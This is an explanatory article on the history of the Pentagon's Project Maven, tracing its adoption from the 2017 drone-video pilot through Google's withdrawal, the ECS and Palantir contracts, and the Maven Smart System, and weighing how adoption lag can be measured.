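# Project Maven from 2017 pilot to Maven Smart System: how fast the Pentagon adopted AI

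## What Project Maven is and how its adoption can be timed

Project Maven is a United States Defense Department program that brings artificial intelligence to military intelligence and targeting. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it with a memo in April 2017. The memo set up a small Pentagon team, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, whose narrow first job was to run computer vision (software that finds and labels objects in images or video) on drone footage. The program's best-known product today is Maven Smart System (MSS), a map-based platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said MSS had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

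How long the Pentagon took to get from the 2017 pilot to the Maven Smart System matters for scenario forecasts, which describe year by year how AI might develop. Every such forecast must assume some lag between an AI capability and its military use, and Maven provides nine years of dated steps to check that assumption against.

### More imagery than anyone could watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the US military flew more cameras than it had trained people to watch. Some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever looked at the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Precise military figures are not public, so CSIS borrows one from the satellite company Maxar, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years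 to review one day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. (Nobody needs to look at every frame of empty ocean, so the number conveys scale and little else.)

Cameron Stanley, a former lead of Project Maven who now heads the Pentagon's AI office, recalled the project's early aim in a demonstration described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. He said that people who stared at a screen for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things, and that software could flag the moments that deserved a look.

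Besides the difficulty of detection, analysts had to combine radar, drone video, intercepted signals and documents that arrived through separate systems in incompatible formats. They sometimes worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. Once they had found a target, they had to use another system to learn which aircraft or gun could reach it. This partly explains how a program that began by labeling drone video ended up with software for every stage of a strike.

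### What an MSS user sees and does

The Maven Smart System (MSS) shows users a map and brings together data from sensors and databases that mostly existed before it. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described it to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay", which is about right. Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024.

Project Maven's computer-vision models scan satellite images and live drone video and draw a yellow box around anything they identify as a potential target. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an article on how one Army corps uses the satellite part of this system, describes how an algorithm processes the image after a satellite passes over, and a layer of detections then appears on all the staff's maps at once. The algorithms look for objects such as missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships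 in ordinary photographs or radar images.

A person then checks the label. If the label is correct, a few clicks (three in Stanley's demonstration) turn the box on the map into an entry in a workflow, the steps a target must go through before anyone fires at it. MSS proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In the Army version studied in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After that, the user can order the strike from the same screen, watch its effects through the surveillance feeds and store a battle damage assessment, the judgement of what the strike destroyed. Newer versions add large language models so that users can query the data in plain English. MSS also adjusts what it shows to each user's role and security clearance,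 which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise.

Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had expanded its use of MSS beyond targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting.

Much of the public description comes from demonstrations by Palantir and by officials who want the system to spread, so it calls for some caution. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video amounted to an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war in the Middle East. Probasco, who watched soldiers use the software at an exercise, calls it a decision-support system and says that people choose the targets.

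### Maven and MSS are different things

Officials and reporters often use "Maven" for both the program and the platform, Maven Smart System (MSS). Maven is the program, which includes several lines of work besides MSS. The most relevant here is the production of computer-vision models at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes this work as analysing imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess. The description correctly leaves out weapons and strike orders, since NGA's models produce detections. MSS is one of the places where those detections appear, alongside data from many other sources.

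The two came apart on the organisation chart in 2022. Until then Maven had sat in the office of the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security. The Biden administration gave the imagery work to NGA and gave other parts to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), a Pentagon office that spreads data and AI tools through the department. CDAO paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that deal with text. (The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relates. The older name fits nearly all of the history.)

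The split also explains why press coverage has Maven becoming a "program of record" twice. A program of record is an acquisition program with its own line in the Pentagon's budget and a place in its five-year spending plan, so its managers can expect funding to continue. NGA gave this status to its own part, under the name NGA Maven, on 7 November 2023, after nine months of preparation, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. The change did not cover MSS, though readers could easily have thought it did, because Breaking Defense (2023) reported it as Project Maven becoming a program of record. In August 2024, Probasco wrote that the Army corps's version of MSS still had no guaranteed long-term funding and that some of the money to develop it came from CDAO. In March 2026, a memo from the deputy secretary of defense ordered MSS itself to become a program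 of record by the end of that September.

### Commands, money and permissions

In the US military, the services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces. Eleven combatant commands direct forces from all the services, either in a region, like Central Command, or for a function, like Transportation Command. A combatant command can therefore adopt a new tool during a crisis even if no service school teaches it. This is roughly what happened with MSS. The Army's Combined Arms Command did not announce plans to bring it into training and education until March 2026, according to Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

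Pentagon funding comes in categories that limit how an office may spend it. Research money pays for work still in development, procurement money buys finished goods, and a separate category pays to operate and maintain them. This system suits tanks better than software that changes every few weeks. Army officials on a different AI project told GAO that five years of development followed by maintenance does not reflect the realities of AI.

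By Probasco's account, 70 percent of the funding for MSS came through a broad agency announcement, a standing call for research proposals, at the Army Research Laboratory. Such a call lets the buyer state goals instead of a fixed specification and change direction when something works or fails, but it does not guarantee funding in later years. NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible, but that they later found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries.

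The next step is accreditation, or formal approval, which can apply to both the software and the AI model. Software needs an authorization to operate on a given network, which an official grants after weighing the security risk. An AI model may need separate approval, for which reviewers look at how its makers built and tested it. NGA (2024) announced a pilot program to accredit models that work on imagery.

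The Pentagon sorts data in cloud services by impact level. Level 2 is for public information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Top Secret networks are outside this scale and have their own approvals. Approval at one level does not cover higher ones, so the same headquarters can receive the same software on a different date for each network.

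### Five milestones for a clock

An adoption lag is the time between two defined milestones, so measuring how long adoption took requires specifying what was adopted and which milestones mark the start and end. Five milestones cover Maven's history reasonably well.

| Milestone | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | A signed order that creates the team | Earlier studies and proposals |
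| First field use | A deployed unit runs the software on live data from a real operation | Laboratory tests and exercises |
| First use in strikes | The software helps forces find or choose a target that they then hit in combat | Live fire at practice targets |
| Stable funding | The product is a program of record with its own budget line | A larger contract, or an order to set up such a program |
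| Regular use across commands | People in every combatant command log in at least a few times a week for ordinary work | Accounts that nobody opens |

The figure in the fourth row depends heavily on whether it refers to Maven or MSS. NGA Maven gained its new status six and a half years after the founding memo, while the September 2026 deadline for MSS falls nearly nine and a half years after it. Both are correct answers to "how long until Maven had stable funding?" The starting point also varies. DefenseScoop's account of Stanley's March 2026 demonstration describes the system as seven years in the making, which would put its beginning around 2019, two years after the memo.

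The milestones also do not have to arrive in the order of the table. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the US military was already using Maven in every combatant command when the 2026 memo came out, though how regularly is harder to say. For MSS, then, wide use came before stable funding. Probasco said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that MSS would not have grown as it did had it been a program of record earlier, because it had so little structure to slow it down. She also said that the services do not really start on formal training and upkeep until they see that status. If she is right, late funding sped up the spread of the software but delayed user training, and a single figure for "adoption" would hide this.

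### Licences, accounts, users and changed practice

The last milestone is the hardest to date because the public numbers measure different things. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October 2026, allowing all personnel in the listed commands to get MSS accounts on the networks they may access. The number of Marines entitled to use the software jumped that day, whether or not anyone logged in. The number of accounts is a closer measure of use, but one person may hold accounts on several networks, and many people open an account for a course and never return. A forecaster would most like to count regular users, meaning people who log in at least a few times a week, but officials tend to be vaguer. The official who gave the September 2026 figure spoke only of people "using Maven".

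It is also not always clear which product a user count covers. In May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 tools on three security domains (Breaking Defense, 2025). Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* and CSIS both gave about the same number for users of Maven Smart System (MSS). CSIS then estimated some 80,000 MSS users a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. But a person who sees NGA's detections in another tool is a user of NGA Maven and may never have opened MSS. If the 20,000 included many such people, using it as the starting point for MSS would overstate the early user base and make later growth look slower than it was.

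Changed practice means that a unit does its work differently because of the software, which login counts cannot show. Better evidence is the number of older systems that people have stopped using, or the number of people that a task needs. Stanley has put the first number at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). On the second, Probasco reports that in exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war, and some of the reduction may come from two decades of better sensors and networks. Still, even a much smaller reduction would mean that the corps had reorganised its work around the software,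 at a time when MSS had no budget line of its own.

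## 2017: from founding memo to first field use in eight months

Robert Work, who had agreed to stay on from the Obama administration, signed Maven's founding memo on 26 April 2017, after Donald Trump had named his replacement. He wanted the new team's first report by 1 May, which gave it five days, including a weekend, as Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data Algorithmic Warfare* (2017) pointed out.

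In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work set the team's first task, which was to field software that would take over part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the jihadist group ISIS. The video came from small tactical drones and larger medium-altitude ones. The team had to organise the labelling of data, develop or buy algorithms, and find the computers to run them on. It then had to build the results into existing programs of record in 90-day "sprints".

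Work also told the team to absorb the other AI projects in defense intelligence, and to move on to other kinds of intelligence once the video work succeeded. He asked for monthly updates and for a formal directive to replace the memo within three months. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was the director, and Colonel Drew Cukor ran the project day to day.

### Why drone video came first

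The team did not start from nothing. Another Pentagon office, the Strategic Capabilities Office, already had a project called Maven that applied machine learning to overhead imagery, and Work's team joined forces with it and kept the name, as Shanahan explained in OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018), recorded on 16 November 2017. Work had also seen a demonstration before he signed anything. A colleague of Cukor's had gone to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, and this was enough to impress Work. (Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, talked to Cukor every Friday for a year, and she is the main public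 source on the project's early failures.)

Experts in industry and universities had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm (Allen 2017, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Shanahan said everybody had cautioned the team against taking on too much the first time, according to IBTimes UK.

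Drone video fitted the advice well, because commercial software could already identify objects in moving pictures. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes one of the team's presentations, in which labels such as "vehicle" and "basket" appeared over a James Bond motorcycle chase through a market. About 95 percent of what US drones and aircraft were then filming also came from the war Work had named in his memo, the campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

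Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, though for several years they avoided the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. In public, Cukor said in July 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. Both can be true, since software can help a person find a target without selecting it. But Maven's founders then picked drone video partly because it was the easy part of a much larger plan, and the project's speed in 2017 reflects only that part.

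### Video, classes and labels

The team began with six members, none of them an expert in AI or even computer science. Most of their work before winter involved data.

The Maven team first needed video. The military had several years of it stored in cupboards, but it was old and the team could not get it to work with current systems, Manson told The Wire China. So the team got permission to collect new footage from the groups that controlled the cameras, such as those on helicopters. Some archived video must have been usable, though, because the first algorithms learned from thousands of hours of recorded battlefield footage from the Middle East, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

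Government analysts and engineers then sorted and cleaned the footage. They also had to decide what the software should look for, because a computer-vision model of this kind can only assign objects to classes that its makers have defined in advance, such as "person" or "vehicle". In the Department of Defense's July 2017 news story *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor said there were 38 classes. Shanahan planned to start with a limited number of classes and drone types and add more of both over three sprints.

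Next, people had to mark the objects in each image. The team tried volunteers from the military services, but their labels were inconsistent, and they sometimes got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. The team then turned to commercial firms, with mixed results. One labelling company supplied software and training so that military staff could label data on both unclassified and classified networks, which mattered because much of the footage could not leave the classified ones.

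By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. If the total was still about 150,000 when Allen published that figure on 21 December, reaching a million would have required more than 20,000 new images a day for six weeks. The team wanted so many because the same truck looks different from another altitude, at another angle or through a worse camera, and a model trained on only one version may miss the others. The military never finished this work, and NGA, which later took over Maven's imagery models, has since put out a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

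### Training on hardware the Pentagon did not have

To train a model, a computer runs it on a labelled image, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. It repeats this an enormous number of times on graphics processors. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars moving its work to the cloud, but nobody had designed those systems for training neural networks, so the team had to build its own computing clusters.

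The models themselves did not start blank. Their makers had first trained them on civilian pictures, and in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) Manson said that the early ones could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, a bridal veil and a groom's suit. The vendors then repurposed them for the battlefield. Four start-ups worked from the same military data and came back with four different algorithms. Shanahan called this the "Darwinism approach" and expected to use those that suited drone video and keep the others in reserve. He gave a harder problem to a large internet company: Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on one drone that can film an entire town at once. (Google was among the firms that Cukor enlisted, though its part ended after employees protested in 2018.)

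Allen attributes Maven's speed to doing the work in parallel. In a normal Pentagon acquisition, separate organisations define, develop and field a product, each finishing before the next begins, which takes years. Maven's engineers gave drone analysts early versions of the algorithms while others were still labelling data and building the computers, so the engineers learned quickly when they had made mistakes.

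### Money and rapid acquisition

The project's funding began in June 2017, according to *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Allen puts the cost at about $70 million. The Department of Defense's fiscal 2020 budget sheet has a research line for the team, with $221.2 million for that year and zero for every earlier year, so the 2017 money does not seem to have come through that line.

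Cukor could also use the department's rapid acquisition authorities. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," he said in July. He said the authorities gave the team about 36 months to learn which work belonged to government and how best to hire industry for the rest. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, created to speed up purchases of commercial technology, helped the team reach companies that would otherwise have avoided defense contracts as too slow and painful.

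In July the team had its labelling company but was still preparing the competition for algorithm developers. On 24 October it met representatives of more than 100 companies at an industry day in Maryland. It was then on track to deliver by the end of the year, according to Pellerin's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. By mid-November the four start-ups were under contract and their algorithms had been through a first round of tests. The competition, the contracts and these first tests on military data all took place within about four months.

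### Somalia or the Middle East

Accounts differ on where the military first used the software in the field. In his November interview, Shanahan said the team would deliver the first algorithms to special operations units in Africa within three weeks. Manson's reporting agrees and names the place as Baledogle, Somalia. But the December 2017 Government Executive article, based largely on an interview with Shanahan, puts the first use early that month at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The CNAS commentary also places it in the Middle East.

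The two accounts may well describe the same deployment. The dates match, and in both the users are special operations analysts watching video from small drones. Shanahan also said that the site had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the Middle Eastern footage used to train the algorithms, a description that fits Somalia better than the Middle East. Officials may have preferred to be vague about the location. The team may instead have gone to two places within days of each other. Either way, the first field use was in early December, so the adoption lag is the same.

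The two accounts differ much more on how well the trial went. In the 2017 account, the software drew boxes around people, cars and types of building in live video from a ScanEagle, a small drone. It ran on the ground computers that received the video, and a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur turned each box into a position on a map, which analysts had previously worked out by hand. A few days into the trial, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Analysts corrected its mistakes, the team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to around 80 percent. Shanahan considered this quick revision one of the project's most impressive achievements and said the first five days at any new site were the time to do it.

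Manson gave Hendrix (2026) a less favorable account in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She said the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people, and partly because the military services had shown little interest, while someone on the team knew a commander there. The engineers had to fit the algorithms onto old systems with heavy cybersecurity requirements, and they cut corners where they could. Cukor insisted that they not break the law but was less concerned about policy. The software assessed each video frame separately, so it might detect a man in one frame, miss him in the next and detect him again a moment later, which made the boxes around detected objects flicker. The early models also produced many false detections, mistaking trees for people, rocks for buildings and, once, a cloud for a school bus.

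The operators disconnected the software. The team then sent someone who knew drone analysis. This person sat with the analysts as free labour and persuaded them to try again. Together they adjusted details that nobody in Washington would have thought about, such as whether the software should mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The first success came during a live raid, when an algorithm picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom nobody watching had seen. By then even the person sent to promote the software had stopped believing it would work. On another occasion, US forces were about to target a farmer walking across a field. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, in time to call off the strike, but the software had detected him very quickly.

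Even after the success in the bushes, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus. This is hard to reconcile with the 80 percent figure, but the two may measure different things. Suppose ten vehicles cross the screen, and the software draws boxes around eight of them and around twelve rocks and trees. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 60 percent of its twenty boxes are wrong. An official describing the project would naturally quote the first figure, while an analyst checking all twenty boxes would remember the second. The team also had no data on how often people make such mistakes, so it could not say whether either figure was better or worse than an analyst alone.

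### What "fielded in eight months" covers

Maven reached first field use in early December, a little over seven months after the memo and about six months after the first funding. The interval is longer if counted from the $120,000 demonstration or the earlier Maven, but the Pentagon was fast by any of these measures. Allen, who admired the project, called it the department's first attempt to use deep learning at the level of the best commercial systems in a combat theatre.

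Maven moved this quickly partly because Cukor chose to send minimally tested software into real wars. He thought that only use in the field would make it reliable and teach soldiers to trust it. Shanahan called the approach "prototype warfare" and said before the first deployment that he expected the algorithms to be imperfect. A conventional program would have done much of this testing before fielding, so comparing its lag with Maven's seven months somewhat overstates Maven's speed advantage.

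The team had also done only part of the first task in Work's memo. The December software handled small drones. In November, Shanahan intended to deliver algorithms for the larger Predator and Reaper the following spring, but by December the target had moved to the summer. A 90-day sprint that began on the day of the memo would have ended on 25 July, before the team had chosen its algorithm vendors.

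Cukor wanted the software to let one analyst do two or three times as much work, but at first it saved analysts no time. Shanahan predicted that for the first couple of months they would keep watching the screen even when the algorithm was tracking everything perfectly well, which he called the worst of both worlds. The algorithm performed worse than he had assumed. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, but many of its intended users remained reluctant to use it.

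## 2018 to 2021: Google's withdrawal and the contracts that replaced it

In 2018, the year Maven's software spread to those 60 sites, the project lost its best-known supplier. Google had signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 to analyse drone footage with its AI tools. The contract ran through an intermediary, the Virginia firm ECS Federal, which The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's part. The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018, about six months after it was signed.

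More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel the contract and stay out of the business of war, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Over 700 academics signed a similar letter. According to The Intercept (2019), Google told its staff the deal was worth only $9 million, but leaks then showed senior executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

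On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the Maven contract would lapse in March 2019 and that Google would not seek another. Less than a week later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But it never gave up defense work entirely, and Greene's division was then pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025 and took a new Pentagon AI contract despite staff protests in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

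### How much time the withdrawal cost

Greene's announcement gave the Pentagon nine months' notice, and Google kept working on the project during that time. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards while a different company maintained them. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in March 2019 that an unnamed technology company was taking over the work. That company would run some of the work on Google's basic cloud computing service, without using Google's AI products.

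The Pentagon had also signed a successor contract months before Google left. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a group that searches procurement records, has traced several of ECS's Maven contracts, and his *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven* (2022) gives the number of one code-named KUBERA. The number includes the fiscal year of the award, 2018, which ended on 30 September. The Pentagon's internal watchdog reviewed KUBERA among a group of awards that began in September 2018, so ECS must have received it that month, less than four months after Greene's announcement and about six months before Google's contract ran out. KUBERA covered ordinary drone video and wide-area imagery, the kind produced by Gorgon Stare cameras, which film an area the size of a town.

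A second company's departure may have damaged Maven more than Google's did. Wingfield and Gold's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition* reported in January 2020 that Apple had bought a start-up, which GeekWire identified as Xnor.ai of Seattle, and stopped its work on Maven. Xnor.ai was presumably the company that had been maintaining Google's algorithms, since Kraus writes that Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its work on the project. There is no sign that Apple gave the Pentagon nine months to prepare, as Google had. If nobody else could maintain the algorithms, Maven lost the results of about 28 months' work, counted from Google's contract, on one of its several lines of computer vision.

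At least one member of the Maven team thought Google had caused a serious delay. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, he wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if nobody had delayed the effort to put AI on drone feeds. He was in a position to know about delays, but the strike is a weak example because the military carried it out without Maven's help, almost two and a half years after Google's contract ended. By then, other companies had been working on the same problem for years.

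The dates don't suggest that Maven's software stopped running anywhere because Google left. The project probably lost some quality and some months on the work Google had been doing, but the public record doesn't show how many months.

The Pentagon also lost some confidence that the best engineers would work for it. An internal memo sent to about 50 defense officials on 28 June 2018 warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative", according to the Center for Public Integrity. More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over from Google, but officials believed that the best AI work happened at commercial technology companies. Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon office of software specialists, predicted that the department would pay less capable people for a less capable product.

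The Pentagon responded by ordering a nine-month review of AI ethics and using humanitarian projects to present its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It chose Shanahan, Maven's director, to run the center. The best-documented delay caused by the dispute was to a policy effort outside Maven. Officials set aside, at least for a time, a plan to tell weapons engineers more clearly that department policy allowed autonomy in weapons.

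### How Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon came in

Cukor began working with Palantir in 2018, while Google was still under contract, and mainly on a different problem from Google's. The usual account, however, is that Palantir took over the work Google had dropped. The Next Web (2019) gave that account in December 2019, after Business Insider reported that Palantir was building AI for Maven to analyse drone video, under the internal name "Tron".

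Early Maven users saw the algorithm's detections as boxes in whatever program they already used to watch drone footage. Cukor wanted Maven to have its own platform that would show the video, the detections and other data together. Palantir and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory were among the organisations that worked on it. Palantir's prototype largely won and became Maven Smart System. Cukor had helped bring the company's software to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks. Palantir needed the work because its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down.

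Microsoft and Amazon came closer to replacing Google. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began $30 million of work in 2019 and Amazon began $20 million of work in 2020, both to help the military identify objects in drone and other aerial footage. Their subcontracts do not mention Maven. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* explained that Poulson inferred the connection from other subcontracts under the same agreements that mention Maven.

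All of these agreements were with ECS, the main contractor Google had worked under. Because Google had been a subcontractor, an arrangement that had also hidden its role, ECS could replace it without the Pentagon starting again.

The ECS contracts grew well beyond drone video. KUBERA included facial recognition, captured enemy documents and other material, and publicly available information about people and their networks. ECS received another contract, PAVEMENT, between October 2019 and February 2020. It paid for models that detect objects in satellite images or recognise sounds, and for a portable data center called Haagen-Dazs at an airbase in Kuwait. AVALANCHE, a third contract from later in 2020, included an "attempt" to integrate Maven with Minotaur. The team had already connected the two for one small drone in December 2017, but connecting them more widely was evidently much harder.

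PAVEMENT alone was worth $142 million, about sixteen times Google's contract. The Pentagon later deleted the public records of PAVEMENT and a related $52 million contract. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defense official justified the deletions by citing exemptions for national security and for agencies outside the normal purchasing rules. Some of the dates and amounts from this part of Maven's history are still public only because Tech Inquiry had kept copies.

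### Buying software under rules made for hardware

The Pentagon rarely replaces a vendor quickly. It budgets separately for research, procurement and maintenance, which suits a product like a tank because planners can predict years ahead when one stage will end and the next begin.

A computer-vision model has no such dates. Suppose snow falls where a drone is flying and the model starts to miss trucks. Developers have to label new images, retrain the model and send out another version. This work could count as repairing the old product, developing a new one or buying a replacement, and each category draws on a different account. Planners prepare the budget long before the snow falls, so an office may well have money in a category it cannot use. If the contract also fixes the specification, the office may have to renegotiate before the developers can start.

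Maven got around this mainly through the Army Research Laboratory's Broad Agency Announcement, which used goals instead of fixed specifications. The team could set new goals for each 90-day development cycle. Probasco credits this flexibility with letting the team move from Army intelligence to artillery when it found a more interested customer there.

Because the announcement was for research, the team could also pay for all of the software with research funds, including the first version of a model and every later update. The software never had to finish development before soldiers could use it.

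Even a flexible government contract takes time to sign, so the Army signed with ECS, which then signed subcontracts with whichever companies the current cycle needed. At various times two companies built competing user interfaces, two supplied cloud services and several supplied computer-vision algorithms for the same task. ECS could keep the better ones and drop the others. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part between 2018 and 2023, and some of the people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. Just under half of the companies she identified had fewer than 500 employees.

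Many of these firms had never worked on a military network. ECS adapted the Secure Unclassified Network for them, which it had built earlier for sharing information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. The network has separate enclaves where a new company can work with only the data it needs. Another contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously, so the companies that made the algorithms were not the only ones evaluating them.

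The last issue was who would own the software. The government usually acquired the intellectual property in software it paid for, which deters any company whose main asset is a product it also sells to others. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Madeline Hart credit Cukor with the rule that the vendor owns the platform and the customer owns whatever people configure on top of it. Palantir therefore kept its core software, while the government owned the logic that people had set up in it for Maven.

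This made it easier for Palantir to take part, but it also limited the government's later options. The Pentagon could fairly easily swap one separately packaged algorithm for another. If it left Palantir, it could take its configurations along, but they would be of little use until somebody rebuilt them for a different platform. Maven's contracts were therefore better at preserving competition among model makers than competition for the platform.

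The companies paid part of the cost of developing the software this quickly, so the government's spending understates the total. Probasco heard of firms that started work before they had a contract, spent their own research money on improvements or took part at a loss. They liked the mission and the technical problems, and presumably some hoped for larger contracts later. A small start-up may not be able to wait that long for its money, so a system meant to attract new companies probably kept some out.

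### What the budgets show

Public figures for Maven's early budgets are patchy, and Kraus describes the program's budget as classified. The project cost about $70 million in 2017. The Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget gave it $221 million, and for fiscal 2021 the department asked for $250 million, an increase of about 13 percent. House and Senate negotiators agreed in December 2020 to authorise the full request. (An authorisation permits spending, while a separate appropriation provides the money.)

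Maven's funding therefore more than tripled in the three years that included Google's withdrawal, so the protest probably didn't lose the project much support in Washington. Google's hopes also look optimistic, because the $250 million a year that its executives had imagined for one company was as much as the Pentagon requested for the entire project in 2021. By then, ECS was sharing the work among dozens of firms.

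### The Inspector General's evaluation

The speed of these contracts raised questions in the Pentagon, where people were used to longer consultations. The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, had completed a still-classified evaluation of Maven in November 2019 and conducted a second between October 2020 and October 2021. The public version of the second, *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), came out that January with many passages blacked out.

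The inspectors examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement that the Army and the Maven team had awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three of the contracts were with ECS (KUBERA, PAVEMENT and BRONZE) and one was with MORSE. The cooperative agreement was with Carnegie Mellon University and a group of academic partners. To check whether the people in charge had monitored the work as federal and Pentagon rules require, the inspectors read the contracts, progress reports and invoices, and interviewed officials remotely because of the pandemic. Their review did not cover the quality of the algorithms or whether the government had paid a fair price.

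They found that the monitoring met the rules and in some respects went well beyond them. The chief of the Maven team served as technical monitor for all the contracts. He and his staff spoke to contractors daily, held long weekly meetings, reviewed the finances every week and inspected the algorithms' performance after each round of fielding and testing. The Army Research Laboratory official who managed the awards said this took so much of the chief's time because few people in the department understood AI development.

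The inspectors objected that nobody had formally written these methods down. Existing guidance did not cover AI, so the team had invented its own measures and procedures as it went along. Without a formal record, if people left or the project moved to another office, their successors might miss problems that the original staff would have caught, and other AI programs could not copy the approach.

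The inspectors recommended that the team's chief put the procedures in writing. They closed this recommendation before publication because the team, after a discussion on 14 October 2021, gave them a description of roles, a standard operating procedure and a Maven acquisition guide. They also recommended that the assistant secretary of defense for acquisition review Maven's methods and decide which ones belonged in department policy or training. Christopher O'Donnell, the acting assistant secretary, agreed, according to Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds*. This second recommendation was still open when the evaluation came out because the review had not yet taken place. O'Donnell's office noted that the Pentagon's newer Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for software that changes often, already contained many of the same practices.

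The evaluation gives only limited support to the idea that Maven moved fast by neglecting paperwork. The team shared drafts with the inspectors during the evaluation and produced the final documents soon after the October discussion, so writing them was apparently not a great burden. O'Donnell's office also suggested keeping the flexibility by using one general plan for monitoring a contract, with detailed criteria that the government and the vendor agree on at the start of each sprint. Maven could probably have done this in 2018 without losing much time.

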